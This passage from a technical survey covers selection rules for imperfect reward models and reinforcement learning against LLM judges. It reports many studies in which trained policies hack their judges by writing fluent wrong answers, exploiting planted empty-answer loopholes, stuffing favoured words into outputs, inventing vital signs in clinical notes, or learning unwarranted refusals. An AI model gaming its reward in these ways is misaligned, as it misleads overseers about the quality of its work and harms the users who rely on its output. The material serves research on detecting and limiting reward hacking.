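| λ | Right on ordinary prompts | Right on prompts with an overrated candidate | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 33% | 62% |
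| 1 | 93% | 26% | 80% |
| 2 | 99.7% | 12% | 82% |
| No limit (best-of-N) | 100% | 0% | 80% |

Setting λ = 2 helps because the overrated candidate leads by only 1 point, while correct candidates lead by 3 on ordinary prompts. If the overrated candidate scored 9, no value of λ would beat best-of-N. The rule depends on the size of the gaps between scores, so a reward model whose preferences are too extreme changes how the rule behaves. Halving every score has the same effect as halving λ.

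Khalaf and colleagues tested soft best-of-N on 60,000 answers to one prompt, with an artificial judge that was accurate except at the top of its range, where higher scores meant lower quality. When this fault affected only the top 5% of answers, the best λ gave about 10% more true reward than best-of-N with about 50 or more samples. A softer rule handles this kind of fault well, so a gain of that size is possible but not necessarily typical. With trained reward models, the best λ reached best-of-N's peak quality without the later fall as N grew. Where the reward model always conflicted with true quality, the best λ was 0.

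### Best-of-Poisson

Best-of-Poisson makes the number of samples random.

1. Draw a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ and add 1.
2. Sample that many answers.
3. Return the one with the highest score.

Khalaf and colleagues designed Best-of-Poisson to approximate the best trade-off between average proxy score and KL divergence from the policy. The exact solution multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{\lambda r}$ and rescales, which is impractical to compute for whole answers. At the same average score, Best-of-Poisson's divergence is within 0.007 of the exact solution's, assuming scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Standard reinforcement learning from human feedback targets the same solution, so a team could use Best-of-Poisson to try out different strengths of training without fine-tuning a model for each.

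The rule still trusts the top score completely, so it doesn't protect against overrated answers by itself. With 30% right answers and 1% overrated ones, its accuracy is

$$0.99\,e^{-0.01\mu} - 0.69\,e^{-0.31\mu}$$

This peaks at 86.5%, with an average of 11.2 samples. Ordinary best-of-N does better, reaching 88.0% with exactly 10 samples, partly because a Poisson draw sometimes yields very few.

### HedgeTune

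HedgeTune, also from Khalaf and colleagues, finds the best N, λ or μ from answers that have both a judge's score and a true-quality label.

1. Replace each score with its percentile $u$.
2. Write the slope of expected quality as a function of the setting.
3. Find the setting where the slope is zero, and round it if the setting is N.

For best-of-N, where $q(u)$ is the average quality at percentile $u$, the condition is

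$$\int_0^1 q(u)\,(1+N\ln u)\,u^{N-1}\,du = 0$$

In the example with 1% overrated answers, the solution is N = 9.996, which rounds to 10. For soft best-of-N, the condition is zero covariance between quality and score percentile among the answers the rule selects. Raising λ helps as long as that covariance is positive. HedgeTune applies λ to percentiles, so a team can't use the same value on raw scores.

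The method works best at a small N. Of 1,000 labelled answers, only ten are in the top 1% by score, but at N = 100 those ten represent 63% of winners. The solution can also be a minimum or, if the conditions for a single turning point fail, the lower of two peaks. Plotting the whole curve first would reveal either problem.

Khalaf and colleagues suggest that a stronger LLM judge or a more expensive reward model could supply the true-quality labels. HedgeTune then finds the setting whose outputs this second model scores highest, so it may reproduce any bias the two models share.

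### Limiting how far selection moves from the policy

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, asked how well any selection rule can do with an imperfect reward model. Their answer depends on the root-mean-square error of the scores over the policy's answers, $\varepsilon$, and on a coverage number, $C$, which is large when the policy rarely writes the best answers. If the ideal choice is one answer that the policy writes 1% of the time, $C$ is 100. In the worst case, every rule falls short of the ideal by at least

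$$\tfrac14\,\varepsilon\sqrt{C}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ on a scale from 0 to 1 and $C = 100$, this is 0.25. Best-of-N achieves the best possible guarantee only with a well-chosen N and stronger assumptions about coverage.

Huang and colleagues therefore propose a rule called InferenceTimePessimism, which penalises the chi-squared divergence between the selected answers and the policy's own. This measure grows faster than KL divergence when selection makes a rare answer much more common. Wachi and colleagues give a version of the penalty that a team can apply to N scored candidates.

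1. Clip the scores to a fixed range.
2. Find the cut-off $c$ at which the average of $\max(0,\,(r_i-c)/\beta)$ over the candidates is 1.
3. Pick each candidate with probability proportional to $\max(0,\,r_i-c)$.

As β increases, selection goes from nearly ordinary best-of-N to nearly random choice. In the soft best-of-N example, β = 0.5 returns the right candidate on every ordinary prompt. On prompts with an overrated candidate, the cut-off is 3.5, so the overrated candidate's score of 5 gets a weight of 1.5 and the right candidate's score of 4 gets a weight of 0.5. The right candidate is therefore chosen a quarter of the time. Overall accuracy is 85%, compared with 80% for best-of-N.

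The cut-off prevents a rare answer from taking over as N grows. Suppose 1% of answers are wrong but score 1.0, 30% are right and score 0.9, and the rest are wrong and score 0.1. With β = 0.1 and unlimited samples, the cut-off settles at 0.58 and the rule returns a right answer 96% of the time, while best-of-N would always return a wrong one. (Soft best-of-N with a fixed λ also levels off, at about 93% for the best λ in this example.)

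On GSM8K, Huang and colleagues found that as N increased, accuracy kept rising or levelled off with their rule, while best-of-N accuracy rose and then fell. However, Yu and colleagues note that the rule struggled to beat best-of-N at a well-chosen N for most combinations of policy and reward model, and they call it too conservative. The user also still has to choose β, and needs labels to check that choice.

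### Lowering the scores of unusual answers

Yu and colleagues presented an alternative called caution at ICLR 2026. It lowers the score of each candidate that looks unlike the policy's typical answers.

1. Sample answers from the policy to a set of training prompts. They need no quality labels.
2. Run the answers through the reward model and save its internal activations at one layer.
3. Train a small network to predict those activations.
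4. Measure the network's squared prediction error on each new candidate. A large error suggests an unusual answer.
5. Put scores and errors on a common scale, subtract a multiple of the error from the score, and pick the highest result.

The penalty adds two neural network passes per candidate, which together take about as much compute as scoring the candidate. Yu and colleagues trained the small network only on answers to GSM8K questions, then tested three ways of choosing among 512 candidates.

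| Accuracy at N = 512 | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 80.3% | 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 8.5% | 11.9% | 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard | 1.7% | 22.1% | 11.0% |

On GSM8K, the combined method's accuracy peaked at 82.6% and then fell to 81.1% as N grew, although the paper describes the method as improving steadily with N. Accuracy with the reward model alone fell much further.

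On the two harder benchmarks, choosing the most typical answer and ignoring the reward model worked better than combining typicality with the reward model's score. The penalty therefore reduced the damage from a poor reward model there, but a better reward model might have helped more. Some of the gain may come from formatting. The paper's case study compares a wrong answer that ignored the required format with a right one that followed it, and a grading program can fail to read an answer in the wrong format.

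The strength of the penalty, set by a weight from 0 (reward model alone) to 1 (penalty alone), mattered only moderately on GSM8K. Weights of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 gave 80.2%, 81.0% and 79.8% at N = 512. Predicting the activations of a randomly initialised network did much worse, reaching at most 74.9%. A more powerful predictor also did slightly worse than a small one, because it predicted the activations well even for unusual answers.

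### Ensembles with a penalty for disagreement

Disagreement between reward models is another sign of an unreliable score. Suppose three models give answer A scores of 9, 9 and 3, and answer B scores of 7, 7 and 6.5.

| | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean minus one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.00 | 3.46 | 3.54 |
| B | 6.83 | 0.29 | 6.54 |

A has the higher mean, but B scores higher after the penalty. The means are so close that subtracting 0.06 standard deviations would be enough to change the pick from A to B. Selecting by the median would give A, by 9 to 7, and selecting by the minimum would give B, by 6.5 to 3.

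The team has to remove arbitrary differences in score level between the models before computing any penalty. If the third model scored both answers 5 points higher, A would have 9, 9 and 8 and B would have 7, 7 and 11.5. A still wins on the mean, but it now also wins after the penalty, by 8.1 to 5.9. Subtracting each model's average score for the prompt before combining the scores removes these differences.

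Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested ensembles of five reward models on summaries and chatbot answers. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models from five pretrained models that differed only in their random seed. Each set of 25 had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test pairs, but two built on different pretrained models picked different winners from 16 candidates more than half the time.

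Ensembles did better than single reward models, and those with separately pretrained members did best. Members that share a pretrained model make more of the same mistakes. Even separate pretraining didn't remove errors that all the models had learned from the same preference data, such as giving high scores to formulaic answer formats or overly long summaries. When every member overrates an answer, they disagree little, so the penalty for disagreement is small.

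Shared errors also limit how much averaging judges' scores can help. In the earlier example, where quality and error have equal spread, one judge has a recovery of 71%. Averaging five judges with independent errors would raise it to 91%. If half of each judge's error variance is shared, averaging five judges raises recovery to only 79%, and adding more judges can't raise it above 82%.

Later work mostly reduced the computing resources that ensembles need. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles that add several small scoring layers to one shared model, and others that train separate low-rank adapters (LoRA), which are small sets of added weights, for each member. The adapters worked better against reward hacking. Other researchers average the weights of several reward models into one, which makes scores on unfamiliar answers more reliable but leaves no disagreement between members to measure.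 Eisenstein and colleagues note that the adapter and weight-averaging studies they knew of used members with the same pretrained model, so those studies don't solve the problem of shared errors.

### How good the error bars are

Penalizing uncertain scores helps only if those scores are the ones that are wrong. If the uncertainty estimate is the same for all sixteen candidates, the penalty doesn't change which one is selected, however accurate the estimate is on average.

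*RewardUQ* compares four ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty: ensembles of small scoring networks, ensembles of adapters, random dropout of parts of a model, and a Bayesian scoring layer. No method was best in every case, and the model's size and initialization mattered more than the choice of method. The ensembles of small networks and the Bayesian layer worked much better on a model already trained to score answers.

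For the two model sizes *RewardUQ* examined closely, the ECE of the predicted preferences was below 10 points. The error of the upper and lower bounds was below 1 point, but this measure only penalises bounds that are too narrow, so a model that always gave a range from 0% to 100% would have an error of zero. *RewardUQ* also didn't test best-of-N, so its results can't show whether subtracting these estimates improves the pick.

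Subtracting one standard deviation from each score can still select the candidate with lower expected quality. Suppose one candidate scores 6 with an error whose standard deviation is 2, and another scores 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5. After the penalty, the first still wins, by 4 to 1.5. But if true quality follows a standard normal distribution, their posterior means are 1.2 and 1.6, so the second is the better choice. The right penalty therefore depends on the score as well as the error.

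### Best-of-N after a safety filter

Many systems remove unsafe candidates with a learned filter and then return the highest-scoring answer that remains. If the filter misses some unsafe answers and the reward model scores them highly, a larger N makes the system less safe.

Wachi and colleagues tested this on 714 prompts from public collections of harmful requests. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generated the candidate answers, Llama Guard 3 filtered them, and a separate classifier checked whether the selected answer was unsafe. The percentages exclude prompts where no candidate passed the filter.

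| | Unsafe picks |
|---|---|
| N = 1 | 9.1% |
| N = 256, Beaver reward model | 13.4% |
| N = 256, Skywork reward model | 6.8% |

The filter and the candidates were identical, so the difference at N = 256 comes from the reward models. On 1.6% of prompts, only unsafe answers passed the filter, so any reward model would have picked one. On the others, safe answers were available, but an unsafe one outscored them 11.7% of the time with Beaver and 5.3% with Skywork.

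The chi-squared penalty kept the rate of unsafe picks closer to that of a random choice among the answers that passed the filter. This reduced unsafe picks with Beaver but increased them with Skywork, to 8.7% from 6.8% for best-of-N, because a cautious rule weakens good rankings as well as bad ones. The final classifier also makes errors, and the prompts were chosen to provoke harmful answers, so the percentages don't carry over to ordinary use. Teams using such a pipeline should measure unsafe picks at their own N, since the filter's accuracy alone doesn't predict them.

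### Conservative scores for reasoning steps

A process reward model scores each step of a solution by estimating the chance that the policy will reach a correct answer from there. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, point out that these estimates are often too high when a strong policy produced the training data and a weaker one writes the candidates, because the weaker policy fails more often from the same step.

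BayesianPRM attaches several scoring layers to one model. A small network weights each layer by how reliable it is likely to be on the current step. The method then multiplies each weight by $e^{-r_m/\beta}$, where $r_m$ is that layer's score, which shifts weight towards the lower scores. Suppose two equally reliable layers give a step 0.9 and 0.5. With β = 0.5, the combined score is 0.62 instead of the average, 0.70. A step that both layers scored at 0.66 would keep that score and rank higher despite its lower average, so this is another penalty for disagreement.

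As with recalibration, calibration improved much more than accuracy. On four benchmarks of questions about images, the average ECE fell from 25.7 points with a standard process reward model to 18.6. Average accuracy in best-of-16 rose from 55.0% to 56.5%, compared with 54.3% for a majority vote. When Qiao and colleagues removed the conservative step, average accuracy was 55.7%. It fell on all four benchmarks, but only by 0.6 to 1.1 points, which is close to the variation between training runs.

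### What caution costs

All these rules can reject unusual but good answers, which are often what makes a large N worthwhile on hard problems. Suppose the policy solves a problem once in 1,000 tries. With 1,000 samples and a perfect judge, best-of-N returns a correct answer 63% of the time. With β = 0.1 and scores from 0 to 1, the chi-squared rule can make an answer at most 11 times as likely as it was under the policy, so it returns a correct answer only about 1.1% of the time.

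Penalties for unusual text or disagreement have the same weakness. If answer A in the ensemble example deserved its two scores of 9, and the third model scored it 3 because its training data contained no such solution, the penalty replaced a better answer with a worse one.

You can measure what the cautious rule gains and loses by running it and plain best-of-N on the same candidates, then labeling both picks wherever they differ. If, in 100 such cases, the cautious rule turns 30 wrong picks into right ones and 18 right picks into wrong ones, the net gain is 12 right picks. The 95% margin of error is about ±14, so that gain could be due to chance.

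### Which rule for how many labels

The number of labelled prompts limits how small an improvement a team can detect. If exactly one of two selection rules picks a correct answer on 20% of prompts, the 95% margin on the difference in accuracy is about 9 percentage points with 100 prompts, 4 with 500 and 3 with 1,000. A team could detect a fall as large as the one on GSM8K with a little over 100 prompts, but would need several thousand to confirm a gain as small as BayesianPRM's.

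| Labelled prompts | A reasonable choice |
|---|---|
| None | Best-of-N with N between 4 and 8. Average several reward models if they are available, preferably with different base models. |
| About 100 | Compare widely spaced values, such as N = 1, 4, 16 and 64, and keep the smallest that does well. |
| About 500 | Also test one or two strengths of a penalty for unusual answers or disagreement, and keep it only if it beats best-of-N at its best N. |
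| 1,000 or more, with labels on many high-scoring candidates | Fit λ, β or N on part of the data, using HedgeTune or a plain search, and test the result on the rest. Consider a separate setting for each kind of prompt. |

Without labels, a small N is safer than a penalty of unknown strength. A small N limits how often a rare overrated answer is selected. In the example where 1% of answers are overrated, four samples give roughly three-quarters of the gain from ten.

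## Using the judge's score as a training reward

Best-of-N uses the judge's score to select an answer without changing the policy, while reinforcement learning uses it to update the policy, which then generates the next batch of answers for the same judge to score. In reinforcement learning, the sizes of the gaps between scores matter as well as their order, and the policy learns to generate more of whatever the judge overrates.

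Several laboratories reportedly train this way. As Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) recount in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, DeepSeek-V4's developers dropped ordinary reward models and had the policy itself grade answers against a rubric. The Kimi K2 team used its model's own pairwise comparisons, and for Kimi K3 a judge writes a rubric and runs a tournament. According to Agnihotri and Kapoor, none of these teams reports whether its judge's scores are calibrated. (DeepSeek avoided neural reward models when it trained R1 to reason, because of reward hacking and cost.)

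### How a group of scores becomes an update

A common training method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO).

1. Sample a group of answers to one prompt and score each.
2. Subtract the group's mean score from every score. The result is called the advantage.
3. In the usual version, divide the advantages by the group's standard deviation.
4. Make answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative ones less likely, in proportion to the advantage.

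Suppose a calibrated judge scores four answers 0.7, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2, and an over-confident judge scores them 0.99, 0.99, 0.95 and 0.02.

| Answer | Calibrated score | Minus mean | Divided by SD | Over-confident score | Minus mean | Divided by SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | +0.15 | +0.73 | 0.99 | +0.25 | +0.61 |
| B | 0.70 | +0.15 | +0.73 | 0.99 | +0.25 | +0.61 |
| C | 0.60 | +0.05 | +0.24 | 0.95 | +0.21 | +0.51 |
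| D | 0.20 | −0.35 | −1.70 | 0.02 | −0.72 | −1.73 |

After step 2, the over-confident judge's advantages are spread about twice as widely as the calibrated judge's, which has much the same effect as doubling the learning rate on this prompt. Dividing by the standard deviation removes that difference but leaves the advantages unevenly spaced. Answer C is reinforced a third as strongly as A with calibrated scores but 84% as strongly with over-confident scores, although C is more likely to be wrong.

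Platt scaling with a slope of 0.26 and a constant of −0.36 converts these over-confident scores back to the calibrated ones. This correction would not change which candidate wins in best-of-N, but it changes every update when the score is used as a training reward.

Subtracting the mean removes an error shared by all the answers to a prompt, such as the judge overrating all four by 0.2. It also removes the arbitrary score level that Bradley–Terry training leaves on each prompt.

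Dividing by the standard deviation can also amplify noise. Four nearly equal scores of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.49 become +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, so a difference of 0.01 that may be noise changes the policy more than the gap between A and C did. When a calibrated judge is unsure about a prompt, the gaps between its scores should be small, and the division removes that information.

### Accurate scores that teach slowly

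Small gaps can also be a problem. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study reward variance, the variance of a reward model's scores over the answers that the policy is likely to write. They prove that the training time needed to raise average quality by a given amount is at least proportional to

$$\text{Var}^{-1/3}$$

where the variance is averaged over the training prompts. Suppose one reward model gives four answers 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.54, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.46. Both rank the answers identically, so every accuracy test gives them the same result. But the second has a hundredth of the variance, which makes the minimum training time 4.6 times as long.

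Multiplying the second model's scores by ten would fix this example, and Razin and colleagues adjust for scale in their experiments. The harder case is a reward model that has wide gaps in general but gives nearly equal scores to the answers a particular policy usually writes. Razin and colleagues prove that the same reward model can have high variance for one policy and low variance for another. This could be one reason why reward models built on a different base model from the policy's gave small gains in PPO in the RewardBench 2 experiments.

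They also show that, in a simplified setting where every possible answer has its own adjustable probability, a perfectly accurate reward model can raise true quality far more slowly than one that ranks nearly every pair wrongly. The theorem doesn't show that inaccurate reward models usually work well for training. It also assumes training without the division in step 3, which would scale the gaps back up, along with any noise in them.

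Better calibration can therefore slow training. In the example with four answers, the over-confident scores have four times the variance of the calibrated ones, so they move the policy faster, but part of that movement is towards C.

### Reaching answers that best-of-N rarely finds

Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, equal to the KL divergence multiplied by a weight $k$. The optimal policy under this penalty multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/k}$, where $r$ is the answer's score, and rescales the results to sum to 1. Best-of-Poisson approximates this policy.

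Suppose the policy writes a certain wrong answer once in 10,000 tries, and the judge scores it 1 point above everything else. Best-of-16 would return it 0.16% of the time. With $k = 0.1$, full training would multiply the answer's odds by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, and the new policy would write it 69% of the time.

If the judge overrated the answer by 0.5 instead of 1, the trained policy would write it only 1.5% of the time, while best-of-16 would return it as often as before. In training, the effect of overrating grows exponentially with the answer's lead in score.

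Real runs stop well before this limit, and a policy can't learn from an answer it never samples. At 256 answers per training step, an answer with a probability of 1 in 10,000 appears about once every 39 steps. But once the judge rewards that answer, training raises its probability, so it is sampled and rewarded more often.

### A calibrated judge against the answer key

Agnihotri and Kapoor tested whether a calibrated judge's scores can train a policy as well as the correct answers can. Their preprint comes from FuturixAI, the company that built the judge.

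The judge is a 26-billion-parameter model built on Qwen3.8-27B, with an extra trained layer that outputs probabilities for a list of options. It receives a mathematics problem and an answer, but not the reference solution, and outputs the probability that the final answer is correct. The team averages this probability over both orders of the options and applies Platt scaling. They say the calibration needs about a hundred labels, but they used 1,024 for the fit in training, all on answers written by four other models.

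Every run trained the policy, Qwen3-1.7B, for 100 steps on 5,584 problems, with eight answers per problem and no division by the standard deviation. Only the reward differed between runs.

| Reward | Accuracy on MATH500 after training |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
| Coin flips | 72.8% |
| Same backbone, verdict-token probability | 75.5% |
| Calibrated judge | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

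The comparison with coin flips matters because earlier work found that Qwen models can improve at mathematics even with random rewards. In this experiment, coin flips added 0.65 points, which could be noise, while the calibrated judge added 4.65. The judge's result was 0.1 points below the answer key's, with a 95% interval from 1.8 points below to 1.5 above.

The control used the same backbone, prompt and kind of correction, but its score came from the probability of the verdict token. The policy trained with the calibrated judge scored 1.3 points higher than the one trained with this control, with an interval from −0.5 to +3.1, so the experiment doesn't show that the extra layer trains a better policy. The experiment tested each reward in a single run, with one small policy and only in mathematics, and scoring the same trained model twice gave results almost a point apart.

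### Calibration while the policy changes

Agnihotri and Kapoor checked all 25,600 answers that the policy wrote in each run against an answer key, without letting the results affect the reward. They could therefore measure calibration as the policy's answers changed, which a test on a fixed set can't do. The ECE was 0.074 for the calibrated judge and 0.141 for the control. If the reward had risen further and further above accuracy, that would have been a sign of reward hacking, but the calibrated judge's average reward stayed 4 to 6 points below the policy's true accuracy throughout.

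Both judges were under-confident in these runs, the control by 9 to 13 points. Since GRPO subtracts the group mean, any part of that error shared by all eight answers had no effect on training. That may be one reason halving the ECE produced no clear gain in accuracy. Another is that in 57% of the groups, the eight answers were all correct or all wrong, so better ranking couldn't help. In groups with exactly one correct answer, the calibrated judge ranked it highest 59% of the time and the control 52%.

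Over-confidence appeared when the team trained only on the 1,758 problems that the policy had solved in at most three of eight attempts. On these problems, the judge gave answers an average probability of 0.28 of being right, but 17% were right.

The reversal probably comes from the Platt constant, which reflects the share of correct answers in the data used to fit it, in this case 36%. On the full training set, where the policy had solved about two-thirds of the problems at least half the time, that constant would tend to make the judge's scores too low. It would make them too high on the hard problems. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest refitting the constant on about a hundred labelled answers to hard problems.

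After 50 steps on the hard problems, the policy trained on the judge's scores reached 74.1% on MATH500, compared with 75.3% for the policy trained on the answer key. The judge's scores gave a weaker training signal because they separated right and wrong answers less. Right answers earned 0.73 on average and wrong ones 0.41, where the answer key gives 1 and 0. Part of the 0.41 was intended, since the reward in this run also gave credit for correct early steps. Agnihotri and Kapoor attribute the shortfall to over-confidence, but a uniform overstatement would have cancelled within each group. The 1.2-point difference could also be due to chance.

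### How fast and how far policies exploit a judge

Weaker judges did much worse in another study. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small Qwen2.5 policies on GSM8K against eight judges, in 12 combinations, with no KL penalty. The judges had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and answered yes or no without reasoning or seeing the reference answer. Wang had fitted each judge's scores to labelled answers from the starting policies, so the scores were calibrated at the start of training.

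The results for the 0.5-billion-parameter policy show how much the judge's acceptance rate can differ from the policy's accuracy. AUC here measures how well the judge distinguished right answers from wrong ones at the start of training.

| Judge | AUC at the start | Answers accepted, before and after | Answers right, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.76 | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
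| OLMo-2 7B | 0.83 | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.84 | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.84 | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.89 | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

Gao and colleagues found that quality rose before it fell. In Wang's experiments, no combination gained more than 4 points of accuracy at any stage, which is about one standard error. To check whether the training recipe was the cause, Wang also trained the policies with correct answers as the reward. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy then gained 5.4 points, so the judges were the reason it had failed to improve earlier. The smaller policy did not clearly improve even with correct answers as the reward, so only its losses are evidence against the judges.

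The exploits were mostly fluent solutions with an ordinary mistake, such as a wrong final sum. A filter for strange text would miss them.

Wang found evidence against the theory that the gap in ability between judge and policy determines how soon exploitation starts. In a comparison that Wang specified before most of the runs, the theory predicted that exploitation would start no sooner in the combination with the larger gap in the judge's favour, but it started 2.6 times sooner. Exploitation tended to go deeper when the judge's starting AUC was lower, with a rank correlation of −0.69 and an interval from −0.94 to −0.14. With only 12 combinations, Wang couldn't formally separate the effect of AUC from that of the gap.

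AUC may also help explain why Agnihotri and Kapoor saw no exploitation. Both of their judges had an AUC of about 0.95 on the policy's answers, higher than any in Wang's study. This explanation is a guess, because the two studies also differ in task, judge size and training settings.

Exploiting the judge doesn't require changing the policy's weights. Wahi describes a loop that rewrote a policy's prompt to raise the judge's scores. The judge gave higher scores to explanations that used certain words, so the loop changed the prompt to put those words in every explanation, whether or not they added anything.

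### Predicting the exploit before training

A judge may have many flaws that a policy never exploits. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested a way to predict which flaw a policy will exploit first. They looked at 14 kinds of answer that contain no real work but that judges sometimes accept as correct. For each kind, they multiplied how often the starting policy writes it by how often the judge accepts it.

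$$\text{exposure} = \text{answers per step} \times \text{share of answers of this kind} \times \text{share the judge accepts}$$

Suppose the policy writes 256 answers per training step. If 2% of them contain one flaw and the judge accepts 60% of those, the policy is rewarded for about 3.1 such answers per step. If a second flaw appears in only 0.5% of answers, the policy is rewarded for about 1.2 per step, even if the judge accepts 90% of them. The policy will probably learn to exploit the first flaw sooner because it is rewarded more often.

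Policies exploited a flaw in 12 of the 36 main runs, which used seven judges. In all 12, the flaw they exploited first was the one with the highest exposure, but in only 6 was it also the one the judge accepted most often. The team recorded its predictions in advance for six further runs with only two kinds of empty answer, and all six were correct. Policies sometimes switched later to a flaw with a higher acceptance rate, and exposure measured at the start doesn't predict this.

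The judge's overall accuracy was a poor guide to whether it would be exploited. A judge with 98% accuracy was exploited on hard problems with all three random seeds, while a related judge with 93% accuracy was exploited with only one.

All the exploitation happened on hard problems, and step 3 of GRPO suggests why. When a judge accepts a share $q$ of a group of eight and rejects the rest, each accepted answer has an advantage of

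$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

If the judge accepts only one of eight answers, that answer gets an advantage of 2.5, whereas if it accepts six, each of them gets 0.5. A worthless answer that the judge accepts therefore changes the policy most when the judge rejects every other answer to the same prompt.

Lyu and colleagues had to plant these flaws. Their original policy wrote such answers only 19 times in 174,760, so they fine-tuned it to write them more often. Three control runs of 300 steps without this fine-tuning showed no exploitation. The study supports using exposure to rank known flaws, but it provides little evidence of how often a policy will find one unaided. An audit also can't rank a flaw that nobody has listed.

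### Judge errors that spread to new questions

A policy can also pick up errors that don't look like exploitation. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained policies of 7 and 8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions or reply "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected one 0 and "I don't know" 0.5. Across 814 runs, they checked which of the judge's errors affected questions outside the training set.

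When the grader's errors were specific to individual answers, the policy mostly did not learn to exploit them on new questions. One artificial grader accepted an arbitrary 35% of wrong answers. After training, it accepted 83% to 85% of the policy's wrong answers to training questions, because the policy had memorised which wrong answers were rewarded. On new questions it accepted 35% to 36%, about the rate expected by chance.

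Rejecting most correct answers to one kind of question did make the model refuse other questions of that kind. Among the 750 training questions, Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered twelve about the capitals of former states. One judge, set to accept only 35% of all answers, rejected eleven of those twelve. After training, Llama refused to name 98% of the 187 other former capitals it could name before. Training hadn't erased the information, because when Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", Llama got 94% of the refused capitals right.

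To test the cause, they changed only the grader's verdicts on those twelve answers, at a setting where it accepted about as many answers as the answer key did. Llama refused 5% of the other former capitals when the grader accepted all twelve and 90% when it rejected them.

The judge's over-confidence helped create the problem. At its normal threshold, the judge accepted 70% to 80% of the untrained policies' answers, many of them wrong, so Yue and Vance raised the threshold. The judge gave "Rome" a 96% chance of being the right capital of the Roman Republic, which was below the new threshold of 98%. Applying one increasing correction to the scores for all questions would have left the same answers rejected, so the team would have needed a separate correction for this kind of question.

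A majority vote of five judges didn't help either, because all five shared the same uncertainty. Overall accuracy and refusal rates were similar to those of policies trained with random rejections at the same rate, so a team has to break refusals down by type of question to find such a loss.

For this task, Yue and Vance could also train the policy without a judge. They sampled 32 answers to each question from the untrained policy. They rewarded the most common answer if at least 20 samples gave it, and otherwise rewarded "I don't know". On average this did about as well on new questions as training with the answer key, and the policies refused only about a tenth of the questions about former capitals that they had known how to answer. It did 3.4 points worse in one of six settings, where the policy often gave the same wrong answer in many samples. The method needs short answers that a program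 can match. Yue and Vance also didn't show that judges' blind spots spread in the same way in longer writing.

### Where to collect labels before training

Recalibrating the judge on typical answers may miss the ones that training will make common. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, ask which answers people should label when they can afford only a few. If $h$ is true quality and $r$ is the corrected score, the trained policy falls short of the best achievable one by at most

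$$\frac{C}{2k}\,\text{Var}(h-r)$$

where the variance is over the answers in the labelling distribution and $k$ is the weight of the KL penalty. The coverage factor $C$ is large when a trained policy might often write an answer that the labelling distribution rarely contains. In the earlier example, the trained policy writes one wrong answer 69% of the time. If the labels come from the starting policy, which writes it once in 10,000 tries, $C$ is at least 6,900.

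The method, called envelope sampling, draws the answers to label from a distribution that keeps the worst case of $C$ as small as possible.

1. Train a copy of the policy against the uncorrected judge.
2. Sample answers from this copy, and keep the ones it writes rarely with a higher probability than the ones it writes often.
3. Have experts label the kept answers.
4. Correct the judge with these labels.
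5. Train the original policy against the corrected judge.

The copy will already have moved towards answers the judge overrates, so the labels show where the judge is wrong. Step 2 ensures the labels also cover errors the copy has only started to exploit. The proof assumes that true quality and the corrected score both lie within a known distance of the judge's score, an assumption a team usually can't verify.

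One experiment used trivia questions in which the user had stated a wrong belief. The policy agreed with the user only 3.1% of the time, but the judge rewarded agreement. Dandapanthula and colleagues calculated the effect of training from the formula with $e^{r/k}$ instead of training a model. Training on the uncorrected judge would raise the error rate to 37.7%. Correcting the judge with 256 labels on the policy's own answers would still leave the error rate above 33%, while using 256 labels from envelope sampling would give an error rate of 2.1%. The correction applied only to the labelled answers, which exaggerates the benefit of finding the rare ones.

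In a test with real training, a 4-billion-parameter policy wrote clinical notes from doctor-patient conversations. The judge rewarded completeness, so it overrated notes with invented vital signs. A language model rewrote the judge's rubric after seeing just eight labelled notes.

| Policy | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
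| Trained, labels on the policy's own notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Trained, labels from envelope sampling | 1.0% | 0.658 |

Envelope sampling prevented the damage but hardly improved the notes. GPT-5.6 Terra, not physicians, rated the notes' quality, so the experiment shows agreement with a stronger model.

Best-of-N approximates this without training a copy first. Winners from a large N also tend to have whatever the judge overrates, so a team that already labels winners has some of the labels it needs. Those labels won't cover errors that only a trained policy would reach.

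### What a best-of-N test can predict about training

A best-of-N test stays much closer to the starting policy than training does. At N = 16, the KL divergence from the starting policy is 1.84. Wang measured the divergence at the point in training when the judge's acceptance of wrong answers had risen 30% of the way from its starting level to 100%. With the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge and the smaller policy, it was between 5.0 and 7.3, which best-of-N would reach at an N of about 400 to 4,000. With the 7-billion-parameter judge and the larger policy, it was at least 13.5, which would take an N of about two million or more. The comparison is rough, because a policy can also diverge through changes in wording that don't affect its score.

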